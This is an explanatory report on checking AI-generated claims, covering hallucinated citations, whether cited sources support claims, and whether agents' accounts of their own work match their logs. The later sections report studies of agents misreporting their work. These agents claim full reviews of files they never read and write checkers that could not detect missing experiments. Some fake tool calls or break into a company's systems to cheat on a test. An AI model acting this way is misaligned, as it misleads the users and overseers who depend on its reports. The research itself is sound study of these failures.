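In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five automatic citation checkers on 104 references, 33 of which had real problems. All five raised false alarms often enough that a person still needs to check their results. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised fewer false alarms (20) but missed 15 of the 33. The references came from only three documents, so the ranking of the tools may not hold elsewhere.

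### What the large audits counted

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They took the papers from arXiv, two similar servers (bioRxiv for biology and SSRN mainly for social science and law), and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each reference's title in two large indexes and then in Google Scholar. Some real references fail such a search, so they used the failure rate from before chatbots spread as a baseline and counted only failures above that rate.

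By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were at least 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, assuming that these trends lasted until December. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. They suggest that the delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants that fill in citations automatically.

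Maxim Topaz and colleagues published the other large audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They took biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and checked the 97.1 million references that carried a DOI or PubMed number. They classed a reference as fabricated if its identifier did not match the cited details and no major database held its title. In 2023 one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure had risen to one in 458, and papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 put it at one in 277. The checker's precision was 91%, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, so roughly one in eleven of the references it called fabricated was probably real, but a steady error of that size could not produce a tenfold rise.

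| Audit | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references in four archives | Titles not found, above the earlier baseline | 146,932 references in 2025, partly projected |
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million biomedical references with identifiers | Wrong identifier and a title in no database | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers |
| Naddaf and Quill | Over 4,000 publications from 2025, in all subjects | Hand-checked failures among the 100 most suspicious | 65 publications |
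| İlter | 9,012 references in 50 surveys on AI | Hand-checked fabrications | 13 references |

The two largest audits differ more in their rates than in their totals. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated citations in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in over three years of papers from the same archive. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* gives the Topaz rate for late 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues report.

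Much of the gap probably comes from which references each team could count. The Topaz audit left out invented references that had no identifier, so its figure is a lower bound. If publishers add identifiers by looking references up, invented ones will tend to lack them. Zhao and colleagues include references without identifiers, but their method would also count real references that have become harder to match since 2022 for other reasons, such as a delay in indexing new papers. They also accept a title as real if several papers cite it, so they can miss a fabrication that other authors have copied.

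Naddaf and Quill's estimate falls in between. About 1.6% of the publications in their analysis had at least one invalid reference, which would mean more than 110,000 publications from 2025. Of the 100 publications they checked by hand, 22 turned out to cite genuine works, and they could not settle 13.

### How much of this is due to AI

None of these audits can show that a model wrote a particular reference. Topaz and colleagues list deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of manufactured papers) as other possible sources. The growth in affected papers gives a rough idea of AI's share. If the 2023 rate had nothing to do with AI and stayed constant, it would account for about a tenth of the affected papers in early 2026, leaving nine-tenths to explain. AI's share would be higher if some of the 2023 cases already involved chatbots, and lower if paper mills have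 since expanded without using them.

Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv subfields with heavier use of AI in writing tend to have more non-existent references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds between individual papers. AI is very likely the main cause of the rise in such references, though nobody has measured its share directly.

### Courts and arXiv

Most of these references had gotten past people who could have looked them up. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv get through its moderation. When they compared bioRxiv preprints with their journal versions, they found that 85.3% of the non-existent citations remained.

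In court, the opposing side has a strong motive to check whether cited cases exist. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in cases where a party relied on material hallucinated by AI. It held 116 cases in May 2025, according to Willison (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the number at 712 by the end of that year. On 10 October 2026 it was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI. These totals cover both invented cases and real ones that a party misrepresented, though Charlotin records the two separately. They omit fabrications that no court noticed, and some of the growth may come from judges and opponents checking more.

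The penalties vary widely. A federal judge in New York ended a case against an attorney who had filed false citations and ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

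arXiv announced a penalty of its own in May 2026, a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", and a reference to a non-existent paper is one of the examples. A detection program looks for suspect papers, and readers can file complaints. Some suspended authors will have to get work through peer review before arXiv accepts them again, typically three papers. Research integrity specialists welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports.

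The volume of submissions is a problem. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that from 1 October it limited how many papers each author may submit.

Such penalties restore some of the risk that is missing when a chatbot gives a citation, because a lawyer or researcher who passes on a false reference can lose money or standing. The court figures suggest that many people who sign court filings still don't check that the sources they cite exist.

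### Whether to ask for citations at all

Not asking a model for references may avoid some invented ones, but it may also leave more claims without support. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot produce 36 academic-style documents under different instructions, and looked up the references in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. The documents had more invalid or inconsistent references when the citation requirements were stricter. When the instructions left citation open, the systems more often made conceptual claims with no support. The sample is small, so the result is suggestive at best, but it fits Naser's finding that none of the ten models gave a formal citation when the question didn't ask for one.

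So demanding citations may mostly replace unsupported ideas with fabricated references. This helps readers who check, because a search can expose a fabricated reference in minutes. Zhao and colleagues could count fabricated references across millions of papers only because indexes of real papers exist, and no such index exists for unsupported ideas. Readers who don't check are worse off, because the same false answer now comes with what looks like evidence.

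If a search for Marlow and Reyes finds nothing, claim B fails along with claim A, because a trial that never took place has no results. Whether reminders reduce missed appointments is still an open question, and real trials may well show that they do.

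## Finding out whether a real source supports the claim

Suppose the manager had found the 2021 trial by Marlow and Reyes in a journal. That would settle claim A but not claim B, the partially verifiable claim that the trial found a 12% fall in missed appointments. The manager would still have to check whether the paper reports that figure, whether it applies to the clinic's patients, and whether the reminders caused the fall.

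When a model can search, most of its faulty references involve real papers. In an experiment described in Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), three models wrote 270 cardiology reviews using web search. Depending on the model, 11.5% to 29.6% of the references were faulty. Invented papers made up only 0.6% of the faults, while 77% were valid PubMed numbers that led to a different article. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, calls inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations a "bigger and more important problem" than invented ones.

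### What a source has to do

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) introduced the usual test. A judge rewrites the claim so that it stands alone, puts "According to this source" in front of it, and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree. For example, "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports this claim even if it never mentions his age, because the reader can work it out from the dates. Judges can disagree about how much inference to allow.

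A claim can pass the "according to" test and still be false, because Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures. *Support* is a stricter standard. A source supports a claim when, read in context, it establishes the claim. Most of the studies below measure something closer to the "according to" test, even when they use the word "support".

The trial could fail to support what the manager wants to conclude in several ways:

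- The figure is wrong. Perhaps 12% was the share of patients who missed appointments, and the fall was much smaller.
- The answer drops a qualification, such as that the fall occurred only among patients under 40.
- The answer presents a correlation as a cause. If the researchers compared patients who signed up for reminders with patients who didn't, the first group may simply have been more organised.
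- The paper is a secondary source for the figure. Marlow and Reyes mention the 12% in their introduction, but an earlier study measured it.
- The answer repeats an unreliable source correctly, for example a trial that the journal has since retracted.

A small change in wording can leave a claim unsupported by the source it cites. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) shows an AI answer stating that the James Webb Space Telescope captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star. The NASA page it cited reported that researchers had used Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time. A source can also go out of date. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes a legal research tool that relied on a standard from the *Casey* decision, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A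 reader who opened *Casey* would have found the standard there, even though it was no longer law.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Liu and colleagues score a whole answer with two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of the answer's factual sentences that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of the answer's citations that support the sentence they are attached to. A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if no single citation supports the whole sentence but all of its citations together do.

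An invented answer with four sentences and five citations shows how this works:

| Sentence | Cited source | What the source reports | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reminders cut missed appointments by 12% | Trial | A 12% fall | Full |
| | News story | The trial took place | None |
| 2. They save money and staff time | Staff survey | They save time | Partial |
| | Budget report | They save money | Partial |
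| 3. Patients over 70 benefit most | Review | Patients over 70 benefit least | None |
| 4. Most clinics now send them | No citation | | |

Sentences 1 and 2 have full support, so recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%. The trial, the survey and the budget report count towards precision, which is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Without the budget report, sentence 2 would no longer have full support and the survey would stop counting, so recall and precision would both fall to 25%.

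An answer that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall and very low precision. An answer with ten factual sentences and only one citation, which supports the sentence it follows, would have 100% precision and 10% recall.

### How often cited sources fall short

In early 2023 Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines and had trained annotators read the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Three people judged each of 250 answers, and any two of them agreed more than 82% of the time. The products whose answers people found most helpful had the least accurate citations, although four products are too few to establish a pattern. Liu and colleagues suspect that the products with more accurate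 citations copy more from their sources, since copied text matches its source whether or not it answers the question.

Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools, registering their plan in advance and reviewing the answers to more than 200 questions by hand. The best tool, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of them accurately, and Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately. These figures don't separately measure how often the cited sources supported the claims, and the products may have changed a lot since 2024.

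Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. They used a program to check 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had web search, about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, only about 17% of five-statement answers would contain no unsupported statements. Just over half of GPT-4o's answers contained none, so either the answers were very short or unsupported statements tend to occur together. If they tend to occur together, finding one is a reason to check the rest of the answer more carefully.

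An earlier version of that work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that the program agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. If it misjudges supported and unsupported statements equally often, a measured rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of about 24%, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

Deep-research agents, which search the web many times and then write a long report with citations, have similar trouble. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on 130 research questions and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim citing it. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on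 the model. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

Support also fell as the agents searched more. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and similar steps) for two models:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Language models may mix up facts from different pages when they have many pages to combine, so a long list of sources is a poor reason to trust a report.

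The exact percentages depend heavily on the scoring rules. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which penalises a model if the citation was meant only for the last sentence. They used a language model as the judge and counted a claim as unsupported if the judge was uncertain. They calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, which is not many for a comparison of 14 models. Some of their questions came from DeepResearch Bench, a test whose own scoring method gave citation accuracies of 78% for OpenAI's agent and 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The same paper reports that the best system on another test, DRACO, scored 65% for citation quality. These results show that unsupported citations are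 common, but the manager can't use them to work out the error rate for a particular answer.

### The source that supports a sentence and the source behind it

The manager's model might have taken the 12% from the trial, or it might have produced the figure from its parameters and then cited the trial because the numbers matched. The answer would look the same either way. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call the second case *post-rationalisation*. In their example, a model produces "Berlin" as the capital of Germany without using any document, and then cites a document that mentions Berlin. That document might state that Berlin is the capital, or it might be about Berlin's night life and not support the answer.

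Some products are designed to write a sentence first, then search for similar passages and add a link as a citation. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, tested one such system and found that its citations covered every claim in only 43.4% of sentences. For Google's Gemini, which attached some of its citations this way in 2024, the figure was 15.0%. Citations were more accurate in systems that chose quotations first and then wrote the answer from them.

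A model that writes its own citations may also choose them by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small open model five passages and a question about who played the Joker in a Batman film. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. Across three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9% to 15% of citations moved to the altered passage, and on a set of web pages 3% did. Wallat and colleagues had found 57% in a similar test, but they used a different model and counted differently.

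In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models' answers came from the passages they were given or from their parameters. They changed a fact, usually a date, in all the passages and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original fact must have produced it from its parameters. This happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases they could classify, across six small open models. The rate rose with the size of the change. One model kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the new date was two to five years away, and in 16.3% when it was more than a century away. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of the answers that came from their parameters, about as often as to their other answers.

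A standard automatic support checker did no better than chance at picking out those answers. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model cites whatever agrees with its answer and so passes a test of agreement. That is a good explanation for ordinary use, but in their experiment the altered passages gave a different date from the answer, and a person comparing the two would have noticed. The checker seems to have been bad at comparing dates, which is a reason to be careful with automatic verdicts on numbers.

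Shaier and colleagues ask only that a source support the answer, which is enough for a reader who just wants to know what the trial found. Abbas and colleagues write that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. This seems too strong, because the trial's results are evidence about the trial however the model came to cite them. But a source chosen because it agrees with the claim doesn't show how many others disagree. To find out whether reminders work in general, the manager should also search for trials that found no effect.

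Where the figure came from matters more for predicting the model's next mistake. Suppose the clinic gives the model its cancellation policy, which requires 24 hours' notice, and the model answers "24 hours" from its parameters because that is a common rule. The answer and the citation are both correct. If the clinic changes the policy to 48 hours, the model may go on answering "24 hours" and cite the new document, which nobody could have predicted from its earlier correct answers. The origin also affects how to fix an error. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that a source that confirms a statement does little to explain why the model produced it. Correcting a document helps if the model took the error from it, but not if the error came from the model's parameters.

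### When one checked part makes the rest look checked

One objection to trusting checkable statements more is that some can be only partly verified. A reader who opens the link and finds a real trial of reminders may feel that they have verified the whole sentence, including the parts nobody has checked. A completely uncheckable sentence would not have given that impression.

Figures from Onweller and colleagues suggest that the objection is serious. For GPT-5.4, every link worked, 93.7% of the pages were on topic, and 47.7% supported the claim. A reader who checks only that the link works and the page is on topic therefore learns almost nothing about whether the source supports the claim, because these checks raise the chance of support only from about 48% to at most 51%.

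Exact quotations make a claim easier to check. If the answer quotes the sentence that reports the 12% fall and gives its location, the manager can search the paper for those words. The search will usually find no match if the quotation was invented or altered. If it does find a match, the manager still has to read the surrounding text for missing qualifications and decide whether the quotation justifies the conclusion. Some software copies the passage directly from the source, so the model can't alter it. Onweller and colleagues mention a feature from Anthropic that returns the exact position of the cited text in the document. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that AI-written research reports should link each key claim to specific evidence, because a log of what an agent did often fails to show which source supports which claim.

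Quotations are also faster to check. In the 2024 tests by Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, people took over 40% longer to check quoted answers that had been reworded, and up to three times as long to check some freer answers. But people found quoted answers less useful. When asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country, one system gave four quotations about the films and directors but never gave the answer, which was no. A report that keeps quotations and inferences separate, as proposed in the forum post described earlier, can still give the answer.

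Even a perfect quotation shows only what the source says. If Marlow and Reyes ran a poor trial, quoting them exactly doesn't improve it.

### A rule for compound claims

Scoring methods often give a compound claim credit when a source supports only the part that is easiest to support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for example, includes instructions for a judge to rate a source as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement. Under such a rule, "Marlow and Reyes ran a trial in 2021 and showed that reminders cause a 12% fall" could pass even if the source supported only the date.

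A safer rule is to score a compound claim by its weakest necessary part. If a source contradicts one necessary part, the whole claim is false. If one necessary part is still unconfirmed, so is the whole claim, even if sources support the other parts.

A claim can't be more probable than any part it depends on. Say the manager is 99% sure that the trial exists, 95% sure that it reports the 12%, 80% sure that its patients resemble the clinic's, and 60% sure that the reminders caused the fall. The manager should then be at most 60% sure that reminders would produce a similar fall at the clinic, and only about 45% sure if the four parts are independent.

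The parts of a claim that the source must support depend on how the reader plans to use it. A manager who only wants to know whether reminders help can ignore an error in the exact figure, but still needs evidence that the reminders caused the benefit. If the paper only compared patients who chose reminders with patients who didn't, the manager should treat the benefit as unconfirmed, even if the 12% matches the paper exactly.

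## Checking a model's account of work it says it did

Anyone can look for the trial in claims A and B. Claim C ("I ran the script and all 14 tests passed") and claim D ("I read every paper in full") sound like self-reports because they describe what the model itself did, but a reader who can get a log of the model's actions can check the claims against it. Many models now work as *agents*, meaning that the software around the model lets it open files, run programs and search the web. That software usually logs each action and its result. In a plain chat, the manager would have only the model's word for these claims.

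### What a log can show about reading

The log makes part of claim D checkable. If no text from a paper entered the model's input, the model did not read that paper during the job, even if it had learned something about it in training.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested claims like D in this way in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, such as vetting 240 mathematical proofs or auditing the 100 files of a billing service, and collected 1,140 runs. A file counted as touched if at least one line unique to it had entered the model's input. Even by that lenient standard, 67.9% of runs left at least one file untouched, although the files would have fitted into the input of every commercial model in the test. Of these incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with a false claim of a complete review, 27.5% with no mention of the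 gap, and only 19.6% with an admission.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. So a reader could learn very little from the claim about how much an agent had read.

These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Smyth and colleagues made the jobs long and demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. Newer models still differ a lot in how often they report gaps in their work. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested agents on finding every document in a large collection that met some condition. In 184 of 200 runs, agents built on two OpenAI models did not report that their search was incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in 72 of 100 runs that its results might be incomplete.

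The exact wording of a model's claim about its work matters. In one run, GPT-6.1-Sol had to find contradictions in 290,956 short documents. It looked at a small sample, wrote a rule-based program to find contradictions, and ran it on the whole collection. The program found 1,523 contradictions among 287,809 documents whose text never entered the model's input. The model could truthfully have said that it searched every document, but not that it read every document. The search missed more than four-fifths of the contradictions.

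### Care and understanding

Even a complete log can't show whether the model read the papers carefully. Smyth and colleagues tested this indirectly by planting errors in the files. Agents reported a planted error 83.2% of the time when their input had included all the lines needed to spot it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. They therefore missed about one in six errors even when they had opened all the relevant text.

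In a separate trial, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with one faulty step. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change, then approved the proof. In those runs, it also reported that every step had a justification and that it had checked the argument line by line. But the faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification, which a reader could see without knowing any mathematics. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given.

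The manager could try something similar by adding a paper whose summary contradicts its own results table. If the answer relied on that paper and ignored the contradiction, the manager would have reason to doubt that the model read it carefully. Pointing out the contradiction would be a good sign, but only about one kind of error in one paper. Neither result would settle whether the model understood the papers.

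### How often work reports are wrong

Programmers already rely every day on coding agents' reports of their own work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions between software developers and coding agents, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported what it had done. That share grew over time, although the overall rate of such episodes fell. In 91.49% of the episodes whose outcome was logged, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected.

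A developer who believes a false report doesn't object, so complaints can't show how common false reports are. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, therefore drew 500 sessions at random from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logs that developers agreed to share, and obtained 435 work reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the log up to that point, and another verified the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those. They did not count a claim as unsupported merely because nobody had run a test.

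Most individual claims were sound, but the accuracy figures Yang and colleagues give for their automatic detector imply that about one in five was false or unsupported.

To see what goes wrong, they went back to episodes that Tang and colleagues had collected, and kept those in which the agent conceded the developer's point. They could compare 339 disputed claims with the records, and sorted them into four categories:

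| Category | Share of claims | Example | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the changes to the wrong place | Whether the requested result exists, and under what conditions |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent cut a checking tool's output down to a line showing that the check had run, then reported "All clean" | The full output |
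| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silence, though no test had singled it out | Tests that separate the possible causes |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as healthy, but the health check was of an older one | Which version the evidence concerns |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. They cover only errors that a developer noticed and an agent admitted, so unnoticed errors may follow a different pattern.

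In many of these cases the agent had done real work; for example, the 225 tests did pass. Claim C could also be true while a sentence next to it, such as "the script is ready to use", was false.

Correcting a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at 3 messages and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer than the rest. These times exclude the gaps before each user message, when the developer may have been reading or thinking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, though some may have been annoyed by the broken software rather than the model's report.

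FaithDetector is a language model with instructions based on the four categories. It splits a report into claims and compares each with the log. On 2,356 claims it scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms. The same model scored 80.42% when Yang and colleagues just asked it to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, against 60% with the simpler request, and 91% of its alarms were correct. In one false alarm, it flagged a claim about a file that an installation command normally creates, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share some of FaithDetector's errors, and they recommend it as an aid to human reviewers.

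### Which run a number came from

Each number in a research report should have a *provenance*, a record of the run, file or source that it came from. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 scientific papers on open research problems and handed over their code and logs. An AI judge found that 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, in which a single failed item was enough to fail a paper. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model grade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6 of those 30.

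Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that the agents had taken about four in five unsupported numbers from the wrong source in their files, rather than making them up. They checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and set aside 45 that were not results. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files, but only for a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 appeared nowhere. Their estimate adjusts these counts for how they drew the sample. In one paper, the error rate given for a new method was a standard deviation from another experiment. In another, the result of a single run was reported as an average over three.

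The four-in-five estimate is weaker evidence of honest mix-ups than it seems. Result files contain so many numbers that a wrong value often matches one of them by chance. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually look like a misplaced one. For example, one paper gave 1.57 as a measure of the extra operations a quantum circuit needed, but the matching number in the files was the time a step took, in seconds. Some of the 47 do look like real mix-ups, but we can't tell from the count how many.

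Finding a reported number somewhere in the files is weak evidence that the number is supported. A simple search for the reported value accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in another.

The stricter program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built also checks the words around each number. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported value, and scores each entry by how many words its label shares with the sentence or table cell in the paper. It then repeats the search with ten nearby wrong values, and certifies the number only if its score is high enough and higher than the scores for all ten. One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and the program certified it because a result file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in the files, but the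 program did not certify it because the best match was a configuration setting.

Human annotators agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92%). A language model that saw the same evidence as the annotators recognised 95% of the traceable numbers. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. The program checks only where a number came from, so even a certified number may come from a badly designed experiment.

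The program certified only about a quarter of the numbers, but annotators could trace most of the rest (57% in one sample and 72% in the other). A reader who treated "not verified" as "false" would therefore have rejected more traceable numbers than untraceable ones. In the first sample, about two-thirds of all numbers were traceable, so an uncertified number was only slightly less likely to be traceable than the average number. The program often failed to certify a traceable number because the sentence contained several other numbers or because neighbouring results had similar labels.

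The program also ignores whole numbers, because most of them are counts, indices or years. It would skip the "14" in claim C. It would also miss an error that the original judge found, where a paper reported ten repetitions of an experiment but the agent had run nine.

### Records that the model writes itself

A log supports claim C only to the extent that it would look different if the tests had failed. Suppose the manager starts out 70% sure that all 14 tests passed. If the test software writes the log, the line "14 passed" might appear in 99% of cases where they all passed and 1% where they didn't. Seeing it would then raise the manager's confidence above 99%. If the model types the line itself, and would do so in 99% of cases where all the tests passed and 60% where some failed, the manager should be only about 79% sure after seeing it.

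The same problem can arise when a model writes a program to check its own work. Lee and colleagues describe an agent, running Claude Fable 5, that planned a set of experiments but left four out of the schedule. It then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the schedule instead of the original plan, so the checker could not have detected the missing ones. The checker reported "41/41" runs complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews. The runs were real and the count was correct, but the four missing experiments were never counted. Lee and colleagues read through 64 runs and found that the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work in 58 of them.

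Tests can also share an error with the code they test. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed attempts to write engineering software. In 71 of them, the agent's program had the same error or unvalidated assumption as the reference calculations the agent tested it against. The manager's script could have this problem if the model wrote both the script and its 14 tests.

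A log that the model can edit is weaker still. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated agents that broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Smyth and colleagues cite its finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The best log is therefore one that the surrounding software writes to a place the model can't change.

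Even an unaltered log can mislead if a tool doesn't disclose its limits. In an experiment in *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a search returned 20 documents from 1920 without disclosing that there might be more. The agent concluded that the archive held exactly 20, and a second model that compared this answer with the tool's output accepted it. When the output disclosed such limits, agents overclaimed much less.

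### Claims of having checked again

Models often add that they have double-checked an answer. Coding agents usually run a check. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents attempted a check after completing a solution in 99.53% of cases, but many wrong solutions remained. When a check exposed an error, the agents fixed it only about half the time.

In other cases, a model says it has rechecked a result when it hasn't. If the manager asks a model to recheck the clinic's missed-appointment rate and it replies that it has, the log should contain a second calculation, or the reply should show the working. If neither does, the manager shouldn't treat the reply as further evidence that the rate is right.

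Asking "are you sure?" may not help much. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tested two models with access to tools. One made an unsupported final claim in 33 of 512 cases, and the other never did. The first model corrected all 33 claims when given evidence against them, but changed none after a reply that contained no information. If the manager finds a failed test in the log, it is better to paste that line into the chat than to ask for another check.

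### Checking claim C

For claim C, the manager, or a colleague who can program, could work through four steps:

1. Ask which run produced the result. The answer should identify the command, the time, the version of the script and the log file. If the model changed the script after the tests ran, "14 passed" describes an older version.
2. Open the original log and read the full output, not the model's summary. It should show how many tests the software found and whether it skipped any. If the file contains only a few selected lines, it may have the same problem as the "All clean" report.
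3. Rerun a sample. With 14 quick tests, that can mean all of them. In a long report the reader should choose which results to rerun, because a model might pick the ones that are easiest to reproduce. If an experiment involves chance, a sound result may come out slightly different the second time.
4. Next time, ask for a report in which a program copies each value straight from the result file.

The last step would save most of the work in the first two. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect it to remove most of the misattribution they saw, though they did not test this. A program can still copy from the wrong file, but a reader can then see which file it used. This works only if the program takes the value from the file, because a model can also type a number directly into a template.

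## What a passed test or an accepted proof establishes

Suppose the log is genuine and all 14 tests passed. Claim C is then true, but the clinic manager mainly wanted to know whether the script calculates the missed-appointment rate correctly. A program produced the test results, so the manager doesn't have to trust the model's report of them. How strongly they show that the script is correct depends on what the tests checked.

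### What 14 passed tests show

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A failure shows that something is wrong, in the program or in the test, but a pass covers only that input. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 1 to 39. The claim that it always gives a prime would pass a test at each of those values but fail at n = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

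Tests can prove a claim if they cover every case. Checking the six possible remainders when n is divided by 6 is enough to show that 6 divides n³ − n for every whole number n. But someone has to justify reducing the problem to six cases, and such a reduction is rarely available for ordinary software. The manager's script, for example, might receive any combination of dates, cancellations and blank fields.

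*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers made the tests in a standard coding benchmark more thorough. A substantial share of the solutions that had counted as correct then failed.

### What a proof assistant does

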